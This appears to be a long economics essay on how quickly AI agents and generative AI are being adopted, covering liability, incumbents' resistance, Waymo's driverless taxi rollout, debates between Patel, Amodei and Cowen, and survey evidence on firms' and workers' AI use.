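4. The agent has to get information and help from people or other AIs.
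5. Partners, suppliers, customers and regulators have to permit what it does.

Bryan regards the first two as technical and assumes, for the sake of argument, that developers solve them. The others depend on people who may not want the agent to succeed. Suppose a car manufacturer uses an agent to choose a new component. Workers may hide how much time the component would save, as the cutters in Sialkot did with the new die, and managers whose careers depend on the choice will try to influence it. If the agent then negotiates a 20,000-page contract, somebody has to sign it, and it is unclear whether that person should be liable for a document nobody could read in full.

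An agent must clear every hurdle to complete a job, so the probabilities of clearing them multiply, as they do for tasks in Kremer's O-ring model. If an agent clears each of the five hurdles on 80% of jobs, independently of the others, it completes 33% of jobs. Clearing the first two every time would raise this only to 51%.

Bryan supports his ranking mostly by analogy with farming, where the large gains came from tractors and electric pumps rather than from driving to market or lighting the kitchen. Tractors only partly fit his argument, because early tractors were themselves immature. Still, improving an AI agent clearly can't settle who is responsible for its contracts.

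Liability can stop an organisation from adopting a system even when it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Suppose a clinic's doctors miss 40 tumours a year, and software working alone would miss 20. If the clinic's insurance covers the doctors' mistakes but not the software's, the clinic has good reason to keep the doctors, and 20 more patients a year get a late diagnosis. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025) similarly argues that company AI projects stall because individual users have to judge the output and manage the errors.

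Radiology may be an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan shows that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better at any identified capability. Liability could explain some of the expected growth, but so could rising demand for scans and the work radiologists do besides reading them.

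### New connections between old parts

Bryan calls the most valuable agents "architectural" disruptions, a term he takes from a 1990 article by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark. An architectural innovation changes how the parts of a product fit together but not the basic idea behind each part. For a company that makes large ceiling fans, a better blade is an incremental improvement and air conditioning is a radical change. A small portable fan is an architectural change because it keeps the motor and blade but alters their size and arrangement.

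Henderson and Clark argued that established firms are bad at noticing changes in how the parts of a product connect. A firm organises its departments around those parts, and its engineers learn which questions to ask each other and which to ignore. These habits save time as long as the connections between the parts stay the same.

Their evidence came from machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for machines that pressed the pattern against the wafer. A newer type kept them slightly apart, which made the mechanism that set the gap much more important. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's version and judged it a copy of their own machine, because they didn't consider the redesigned mechanism important. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

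Bryan extends the idea from products to organisations and societies. An employee can try a chatbot without asking anyone, but an agent that places orders affects budgets, job descriptions and contract law. He advises firms to loosen rules that assume the old arrangement. For example, an IT department that reviews every program as if it were a major purchase can't make much use of agents that write a program for a single project.

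Kasper failed because it overlooked a change, and Canon was free to replace it. The comparison with taxi drivers and lawyers is limited because they have noticed AI, and the law can stop a newcomer from replacing them.

### How incumbents block adoption

The economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott made this kind of obstruction central to their explanation of why some countries are poor. In the model in their 1999 article "Monopoly Rights", a group of workers who know an old technology has a legally protected right to decide how an industry operates. A firm with a better technology can enter only by spending resources to overcome their resistance. In their calculations, removing such rights raises output roughly threefold with no increase in inputs. That figure depends on the model's assumptions and isn't a measurement of any country, but it shows that blocked adoption could greatly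 reduce output.

How hard incumbents resist AI should depend on how much demand grows when prices fall. Suppose ten lawyers write all the wills in a town, and AI lets each of them write five times as many. If lower prices double the number of wills people want, the town needs only four lawyers. If demand rises tenfold, it needs twenty, and the lawyers might welcome AI.

Licensing gives incumbents a legal way to resist. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice, and most prevent anyone else from owning a law firm. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) warn in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that these rules may keep consumers from using what AI can already do. A software company can sell a lawyer a tool that drafts an answer to an eviction notice, but it may break the law by selling the same tool to the tenant.

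The rules protect the public as well as lawyers, because a tenant who relies on bad advice can lose a home. There are other obstacles too. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Engstrom on the Puzzle of Anemic Legal Tech* (2026), legal technology for ordinary people persistently lags behind the rest of the economy, and possible reasons include weak technology and courts' uneven computer systems. More legal output may also achieve little if both sides use AI to write longer filings.

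### Driverless taxis, 2009 to 2026

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. The table shows how long each later step took.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin in one of its cars |
| October 2020 | Anyone in part of the Phoenix area can take a driverless taxi |
| August 2023 | California approves paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night |
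| June 2024 | Waymo opens the San Francisco service to everyone |
| September 2026 | Waymo operates in 14 cities |

The city count comes from Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026) reproduces Bloomberg's fleet estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. They add up to at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest markets, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

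Passengers in California took 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state that quarter, nearly half of them without a passenger. The total was only about 0.04% of the distance all vehicles travel there. If that share grew by 50% a year, it would take almost 14 years to reach 10%.

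Law explains little of the time Waymo took before 2020. Arizona had welcomed driverless testing with few conditions, but Waymo still needed 11 years from the start of the project to open a public service there. The legal delay is easier to see in San Francisco, where Waymo applied in December 2022 for the last permit it needed to charge for rides across the city and waited about eight months.

In Phoenix, where the law does little to stop the service from growing, Waymo had a little over 500 cars after six years. The remaining limits must be mostly cost, the supply of cars and the company's own caution. Dallas is similar. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company took riders from a waiting list for six months before it opened the service to everyone in August, and it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

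Some of that caution responds to real failures. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes traffic jams on 4 July and cars that malfunctioned during power cuts. Remote staff still helped cars about four times per 100 rides in California in the third quarter. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in mid-2026 and then had to stop again. *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that California restricted Waymo's freeway driving after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, and that the company then paused freeway rides everywhere.

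In a few large cities, law is the main visible obstacle to driverless taxis. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's absence there to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. After a union representing 70,000 drivers objected, Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). The New York, Boston and Washington areas, where Waymo's expansion has stalled, contain roughly a tenth of the American population, though probably a larger share of its taxi passengers. Nobody can know how well the cars would perform in Manhattan until they have driven there at scale.

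Liability and payment have mattered much less for driverless taxis. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it can't leave liability with a user such as a doctor or an office worker, and passengers pay for their own rides. Medical AI faces both problems, so its adoption may take longer than that of driverless taxis.

### Whom a delay protects

One way to tell whether a delay protects the public or is protectionist is to ask whether a company could end it by making its product safer. California's freeway restriction seems to pass this test, because Waymo can train its cars to avoid construction zones. The state's suspension of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 also seems to pass, since it came after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet and regulators said the company had withheld video of it. The objection that driverless taxis would take drivers' jobs fails the test, because making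 the cars safer would not reduce the number of jobs lost.

Campaigns often combine economic and safety arguments. At a Massachusetts hearing in October 2026, groups warned of both kinds of risk, according to *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026). Lobbying spending isn't a reliable way to identify protectionists either. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that the two companies together spent more than $15 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, but $12.7 million of the lobbying it reports came from an Uber-backed group seeking changes to insurance.

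Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of defending the status quo for its own sake, since the cars are safer than human drivers. The evidence on injuries is good. A study of 57 million miles, by researchers mostly from Waymo, found that the cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Evidence on deaths takes longer to gather, but Waymo's Californian fleet now covers RAND's 275 million miles in about two years. A ban made sense in 2018 because nobody had the data, but it is much harder to defend on safety grounds today.

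Drivers' incomes are a legitimate concern, particularly for those who borrowed to buy a car or a taxi licence. But a city could compensate them directly, perhaps funded by a charge on each driverless ride. A ban protects their incomes by denying every passenger, including people who can't drive, the use of the service.

### Competition between firms and states

Competition creates pressure to shorten both kinds of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that firms in many industries, including steamboats and meatpacking, competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost of accidents. In self-driving, Waymo, the most cautious company, now leads, while Cruise has closed and Uber has sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think caution contributed to Waymo's success. Their comparison covers only four companies, too few to establish this, although losing its permit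 clearly hurt Cruise.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country's rise depends more on spreading new technologies through its economy than on inventing them or dominating the newest industries. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to its spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. Similarly, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States used computers more widely. Ding gives most of the credit to education that trained many ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

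America's size and resources also helped, and a handful of historical cases can't show how much each cause contributed. But if Ding is right, a government that fears falling behind should remove obstacles to using AI as well as pay for research. The advantage took decades to appear in his cases, though, while a governor could lose the votes of angry drivers at the next election.

Competition from other places also puts more pressure on protective rules when the work can be moved. If one state makes it hard to process insurance claims with AI, insurers can move the work elsewhere. Taxi rides in New York have to be provided there, so the city's drivers are safer from outside competition than its claims clerks. Rules that protect incumbents will probably last longest in local services such as taxis, courts and nursing.

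A government in a hurry may remove the wrong rules, but it can cut delay without giving up much protection. Vaccines have usually taken years to develop, yet regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Companies tested them on tens of thousands of people, but saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by building production capacity before they knew the results, often with public money. They still had to wait for enough volunteers in the trials to catch the disease.

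## Whether AI can supply the complements it lacks

AI can help with its own introduction, which electric motors, tractors and spinning machines could not. People had to design the factories, train the workers and write the rules. AI can already write the software that connects it to a company's records, teach the staff to use it, and draft a plan for reorganising their work. If it did all this well enough, the decades that electricity took would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

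AI could get round a shortage of complements in four ways:

- It could act as an integrator, doing the work that consultants and engineers now do when a firm installs a new system.
- It could fill a job that already exists, as a new employee does, so that the firm has little to redesign.
- New firms could build themselves around AI and take customers from older firms that change slowly.
- Developers could copy what one system has learned to all the others, so that nobody has to teach the same lesson twice.

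In *AI Deployment and Productivity*, Nomura and Tatsumi (2026) explain why an integrator would be valuable. They argue that a key bottleneck is firms' ability to build AI into their production systems, rather than access to the best models, and that the work of integrating it may at first absorb part of the gains.

AI could bring large gains by filling existing jobs, even without reorganisation. An electric motor in an old factory saved fuel, which was at most about 3% of production costs. An AI system that did whole jobs would save wages, which are about half of all costs in the economy.

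Copying AI agents matters most where training takes a long time. If an insurer needs three months to train each of 400 claims clerks, the training takes 100 years of working time in total. The insurer would have to teach an AI agent only once and could then copy it. Second Thoughts cites a more ambitious version from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which Google makes a million copies of AI equivalents of its star engineers, with the engineers' unwritten knowledge included.

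But copying tends to happen within firms rather than between them. The Indian weaving mills copied new management practices from other plants under the same owner but hardly at all from other firms. In a draft of their study of American factories, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that spillovers within firms reduced the early losses from AI. An insurer whose AI agent has learned to spot fraud has no reason to let its supplier pass that skill to a rival.

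### The most eager adopters

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy. The group, which also wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, says that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive users will determine how fast the change happens.

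A hospital that wanted a sepsis prediction tool needed meetings, a budget, computer experts and training sessions, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to type in the treatment plan. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It attributes this rapid adoption to AI's generality and its partial resemblance to a person. A lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal, often without asking her firm.

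These figures count anyone who uses AI, however little. The doctor still sees the same number of patients and signs the prescription, so the hospital may produce no more than before. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, because a politician's aide could get a whole tariff policy from a single session. That is a good point about decisions, but it doesn't apply to work such as nursing, which has to be done day after day.

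The group also disputes the lesson Narayanan and Kapoor draw from self-driving cars, that real-world learning has to be slow when mistakes are dangerous. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, and future AI might learn from equally little experience. This would shorten development, but not necessarily approval. Governments license teenagers after a short test because they know roughly how teenagers fail, and because a teenager who drives badly controls only one car. Since a flaw in a driverless system affects the whole fleet, regulators would still want millions of miles of evidence.

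Much of the disagreement is about which adopters matter. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mostly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and the group concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories. Laboratories face little regulation and know the product well, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals even if the AI Futures Project is right about laboratories. The group expects superintelligent AI to overcome some remaining obstacles by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, but officials would still have to agree.

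### Slow uptake as a sign of missing abilities

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel rejects the idea that slow diffusion is holding AI back. He calls it "cope", a comforting excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs require.

Patel compares AI with a new employee. Companies hire people all the time, even though they can't easily tell who is good and a bad choice is expensive. A model with human abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read the company's messages and documents in minutes, and a manager who liked one copy could start another. Patel also borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy without waiting for anyone to redesign it. Patel argues that if AI were as capable as they are, companies would already be spending trillions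 of dollars a year on it.

Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that nobody can afford to build a training programme for every small task in every laboratory, whereas a person learns them from a few words of feedback.

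Low spending on AI is weaker evidence of missing abilities than Patel suggests, because competition could push the price of AI labour far below a human wage. At 1% of the human wage, AI could do a tenth of the work while AI companies earned a thousandth of what workers earn. The comparison with immigrants also ignores the legal permission some work requires. Even a skilled surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to repeat years of hospital training before operating there. AI systems also can't sign contracts, lose a licence or go to court, as immigrants can.

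Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the importance of diffusion when Patel interviewed him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. His example was Claude Code, a programming agent that any developer can set up easily. He said start-ups adopt such products many months before a large food company does, because the larger company has to put them through legal, security and compliance checks and its leaders have to explain the purchase to the managers below them. Both can buy the same product, so missing abilities can't explain the whole difference. Amodei has an interest in saying that his product is better than its sales suggest, but he was describing a delay of months, and he agreed that AI did not yet match people in general.

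An experiment with start-ups supports him. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a March 2026 working paper, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue figure is less reliable because a few very successful start-ups can have a large effect on the average. The information did not improve the models, so a lack of ideas about how to use them must have been holding some of these firms back.

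Patel's experience in his own business supports the opposite view. He has tried for years to get models to pick the best clips from a transcript, a task that involves only text and needs nobody's permission. He rates their work at about seven out of ten and still hires people, because he can't teach a model his taste over several months the way he can teach an editor.

Programming may have avoided this problem because the code records most of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei says a model can absorb by reading what might take a new engineer six months to learn. A model that can't learn on the job is much more useful to a company that writes things down, so it can be hard to tell a missing ability from a missing complement.

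Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November he had changed his mind. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

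Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still argues that companies use AI so little because models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, he says, but it can't be his video editor. He thinks most of the delay would end soon after a laboratory released a model that could learn on the job, and he now expects such a model much earlier than he used to.

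### Slow institutions and self-improving technology

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which would make the economy about 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. He expects a slow takeoff even though he is as optimistic about the technology as the people building it. He argues that even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how quickly regulators approved them. Government and other slow sectors also take up a growing share of the economy, as Baumol described.

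Cowen also argues that people will soon be the weakest members of any team that includes AI, so smarter models will add little to what the team achieves. This holds only while the people stay on the team, and in Kremer's O-ring model firms have a growing reason to replace them. Cowen's argument therefore applies best where the law or customers require a person.

His drug example also leaves out an indirect route, in which AI could choose better candidates for trials. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI raised this to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, though each would still take years to test.

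Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, made a similar argument in February 2026, in a note by Frank Flight. The note responded to a speculative scenario by Citrini Research and Alap Shah about an economic catastrophe in 2028. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that investors had spent a week discussing the scenario. Flight wrote that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption", meaning that a technology's ability to improve itself does not by itself make companies adopt it ever faster. He expects adoption to follow the usual S-curve, because reorganisation is costly and regulation follows. He adds that rapid automation would raise the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks.

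Flight is right that self-improvement alone doesn't speed up adoption, since a better model doesn't make an insurer's board meet more often. But adoption that follows an S-curve can take four years or forty. Computing costs also become less of a limit over time, because a given AI task keeps getting cheaper to run. And adoption could partly accelerate itself if better models made each installation cheaper. The size of that effect depends on how much of the installation AI can do.

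### Going through the complements

Suppose an insurer needs 20 months to introduce AI claims agents: eight to write the software, four to put its records in order, three to train staff and five to get approval from its board and regulator. If AI does the software and records work almost instantly and halves the training time, the project still takes about six and a half months, roughly a third of the original time. Further improvements in AI would save at most another month and a half unless they also shortened the approval.

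| Complement | What AI can make | What it can only speed up | What depends on human consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Connections between systems, rewrites of old programs | Tests on live work | Access to systems, the decision to switch |
| Data | Synthetic examples, tidied records | Collecting facts nobody wrote down | Use of private or secret records |
| Training | Lessons, answers to questions | Practice | Staff's willingness to learn |
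| Process design | Draft procedures | Finding out which ones work | Cooperation from staff |
| Trust | Test results, explanations | Building a track record | The decision to rely on the system |
| Legal authority | Applications, draft contracts | Official review | Permission, acceptance of liability |
| Physical plant | Designs, schedules | Manufacture and construction | Planning permission |

AI comes closest to supplying its own complements in software. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and the same skill can connect an agent to an insurer's old computer system. Amodei gives the example of an old program that checks each new model before release and needs rewriting. He says the model can rewrite it, but someone has to tell it to and then wait.

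Whether AI can supply the data it lacks depends on the kind of data. Patel describes a study, carried out with a Princeton student, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the gains in data came mainly from improved filtering and synthetic text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so AI may soon do much of it too.

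A firm's own knowledge is harder to get. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) argues that AI relies heavily on data and feedback from the setting where it is used, and that factors outside the firm largely determine whether suitable data exist. Synthetic data can't reveal why a claims manager approved an odd claim in 2019 if she never wrote down her reason. An AI system could interview her, but she might keep quiet if she thought it would replace her, much as the cutters in Sialkot misled their employers about the new die.

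AI can produce training material for almost nothing. The customer-support agents who learned from an AI assistant kept some of their gains when it broke down. But people still need time to practise, and the Turkish students who got their answers from a chatbot learned less. If AI does the whole job, most training becomes unnecessary, except for the people who check its work.

Firms seem to have good management before they adopt AI more often than they gain it from AI. *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) reports that better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI, but not more likely to adopt robots or specialised software. AI can easily draft a new procedure, and the experiment with start-ups suggests that ideas alone can help a firm that is already eager to change. Running the procedure is harder for AI. According to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026),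 shops run by AI got worse over long periods unless people gave the AI substantial supporting software and rules. The experiments it cites date from 2025, so current models may do better.

People gain access to AI faster than they come to trust it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) discusses a workplace study in which agents based only about 38% of their messages on an AI assistant's suggestions, with similar shares for skilled and unskilled agents. Some agents may have been right to ignore the suggestions. Users would trust better models more because those models would make fewer mistakes, but they would need time to notice the improvement.

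Institutions can shorten that wait by taking on the risk. Fortune cites Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. A government authority set the standards and took responsibility for them, so people did not have to judge whether the technology was reliable. The payment system built on it now handles about 20 billion transactions a month. An AI system can help show that it is reliable, but somebody with money and legal standing has to promise to pay for its mistakes.

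Of the complements AI lacks, legal authority depends most on consent. AI can prepare an insurer's application in an afternoon, but if every insurer uses it this way, the regulator's queue gets longer. The regulator could use AI to review applications faster, if it chose to and the law allowed it. Consent is not enough for physical plant, since a substation needs a transformer even when everyone wants it built.

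### Firms built around AI

In Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), the economist Eric Crampton accepts Flight's account of slow institutions but suggests that new firms could drive slow adopters of AI out of business. Surveys that count firms or workers might miss this. Suppose a tenth of an industry's firms, with a tenth of its sales, rebuild themselves around AI and double their sales every year while the industry's total sales stay the same. After three years they have 80% of the market.

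New firms have an advantage in reorganising because they have no old routines to abandon. McElheran and colleagues found that the early losses from AI fell mostly on older businesses. *Organizing Intelligence* cites research by Kim and Koning, and by Ewens and Giroud, showing that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other start-ups founded at the same time. They also have flatter hierarchies and smaller shares of managers and entry-level staff.

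If these start-ups produce as much as their peers, and wages make up 60% of costs, employing 25% fewer staff would lower their costs by about 15%. The staffing figures don't show whether their output is equal. A 15% cost advantage would win customers, but an established firm that has already paid for its systems could hold out for years, as the owners of old steam factories did.

New businesses have usually been slow to replace old ones. Online sales grew from under 1% of American retailing in 1999 to about 16% in 2024, and some of those sales went to old retailers' websites. In French cotton spinning, better-run newcomers took more than three decades to replace the worst mills. Even where replacement drives productivity growth, the newcomers may belong to established companies. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that new shops replacing less productive ones accounted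 for almost all the productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s, and large national chains had opened many of the most important new shops.

Established firms may also benefit more from AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists a study of European and American firms from 2019 to 2024 in which AI adoption raised labour productivity by about 4%, with most of the gain at large firms. Start-ups can displace incumbents, but incumbents can also learn from them. In *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), companies benefited from other firms' AI expertise mainly when those firms had flat hierarchies. Doubling the measure of such expertise was associated with only about 0.5% more sales from the same inputs.

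AI companies have grown much faster than any of these precedents. Anthropic's revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 and $10 billion in 2025, though Amodei expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026. Anthropic's growth shows how quickly customers will buy a new product, but the company did not have to take over an older company's customers, licences and obligations to sell it.

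A new insurer with 0.1% of its market would need nine years to reach half of it if its share doubled every year, and less than three if its share grew tenfold every year. But regulators require insurers to hold more capital as they take on more risk, so an insurer growing tenfold a year would need to raise capital almost as fast, even if it employed very few people. In other sectors, new firms may be unable to enter. Nobody can start a rival tax office, and a government that runs most of a country's hospitals decides how quickly they change.

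## What AI adoption and productivity figures show so far

If AI can supply many of its own complements, firms should benefit from it sooner than factories benefited from electric motors. So far, about a quarter of American firms and two fifths of American workers use AI, mostly for a small part of their work. The measured gain in output is small.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The longest regular record of business AI use comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses were using AI in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) puts the figure at 25.0% by 1 November 2026.

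*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces part of that rise to a change in the survey's wording. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully say no. The bureau now asks about "any of its business functions", and 17.3% of businesses said yes in the first survey with the new wording. Under this broader question, adoption rose by about eight percentage points in a year. In October 2026, an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but the rate changed little, from 24.6% just before to 24.2% just after.

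Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' plans with what they did. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did.

Other sources give much higher rates. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in four countries. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a quarterly survey of American workers, and Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a Gallup poll. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census figures with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from Ramp, which issues corporate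 payment cards.

| Data | Period | Rate | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | October 2026 | 25% of firms | A firm that used AI in the last two weeks |
| Quarterly worker survey | April–June 2026 | 39% of workers | Anyone who used generative AI for work last week |
| Gallup | February 2026 | 50% of employees | Anyone who uses AI at work at all |
| Ramp | September 2026 | 56% of firms | A business in Ramp's records that paid for AI that month |
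| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% of firms | A firm whose executive picks at least one AI technology from a list |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% of respondents | Anyone whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

### Why the rates differ so much

A large firm is more likely than a small one to have at least one employee who uses AI. If each employee had a 1% chance of using it, independently of the others, about 5% of firms with five employees would have a user, compared with 92% of firms with 250. Adoption rates are therefore higher in surveys that give large firms more weight.

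In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Census Bureau's 18% adoption rate for late 2025 with the 78% found in the American part of the executive survey. The executive survey weights firms by employment, so 78% is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 27% of jobs, and large firms are the most likely to use AI. Allen thinks the different mix of firms in the two surveys probably explains much of the gap.

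Weighting alone seems to explain about a quarter of the 60-point gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the Census figure of 18% rises only to 32% when weighted by employment. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The executives chose from a list that included machine learning, robots and autonomous vehicles, and if only language models count, the American figure falls from 78% to 54%.

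People answering the Census survey also seem to be stricter about what counts as using AI. Only 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees report using it. Since 39% of American workers use generative AI for their jobs in a given week, nearly every firm of that size must have some users. Whoever fills in the form either doesn't know about them or doesn't think a few employees using a chatbot means the business uses AI.

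Even surveys of workers give different figures. A Federal Reserve household survey in October 2025 found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. A month later, the quarterly worker survey put the share at 41%. Following one survey over time is therefore safer than comparing two.

### How heavily people use it

Most workers who use generative AI on the job do not use it every day. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used it at work, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. But in fewer than 3% of individual job tasks do at least half of the people doing the task use AI for it. In November 2026, economists similarly described AI use to the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh,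 as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

The share of work hours that AI assists is a better measure of intensity. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) initially estimated that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5% of American work hours. According to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, they converted this into a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875%, which amounts to assuming that AI makes each assisted hour 25% more productive. The paper's October 2025 revision raised the range of assisted hours to between 1 and 7%.

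The same economists now publish a single figure every quarter. By the second quarter of 2026, generative AI assisted 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2% of work hours. Assisted hours have grown by about half since 2024, when the new series starts at 4.1%. The old upper limit of 3.5% comes from a different measure, so comparing it with 6.3% would overstate the growth.

Most of that growth came from new users. The share of workers using AI in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing AI-assisted hours by the number of users gives an average of about 5.8 hours per 40-hour week in 2024 and 6.4 hours in 2026. New users probably use AI less at first, so experienced users may have increased their use by more than the average did. Still, there is little sign that the typical user now uses AI for a much larger part of the job.

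The survey may miss some of the heaviest use. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* explains that workers report how many extra hours they would have needed without AI, and the highest answer is "more than 4". A programmer whose agents did three days' work would be in the same group as one who saved five hours. "Assisted hours" is also an awkward measure for an agent that works while its user is in a meeting.

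### What 6,000 executives noticed

*Firm Data on AI* covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026. Most were chief executives or finance chiefs. Central banks helped recruit participants in three of the four countries. The share of firms using AI ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

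The first version of *Firm Data on AI* reported that over 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity in three years. In the March 2026 revision, 89% had seen no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, and more than 90% had seen none on employment. Similarly, in a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their number of staff in the previous six months, and the rest were almost evenly divided between increases and cuts.

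On average, executives reported that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years. Yotzov and colleagues calculated this average from broad categories, counting any gain below 5% as 2.5% and any larger gain as 7.5%, so the second decimal place means little.

American workers said generative AI was saving them 2.0% of their hours in late 2025, about seven times the productivity gain that American executives reported. The gap could arise because workers who finish a task early may spend the time on something that doesn't raise sales, or take a longer break. Executives may also fail to notice a 2% gain spread over three years, since prices, customers and staff change by more than that. Workers could easily overestimate their savings too, because they have to imagine how long the job would have taken without AI.

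The executives expect AI to raise productivity by another 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly 0.5% a year. American executives expect 2.3% over the same period. Yotzov and colleagues show that people in these panels have predicted their firms' sales and employment well, but those forecasts were for one year ahead in ordinary business conditions, and the executives have no track record of predicting the effects of AI.

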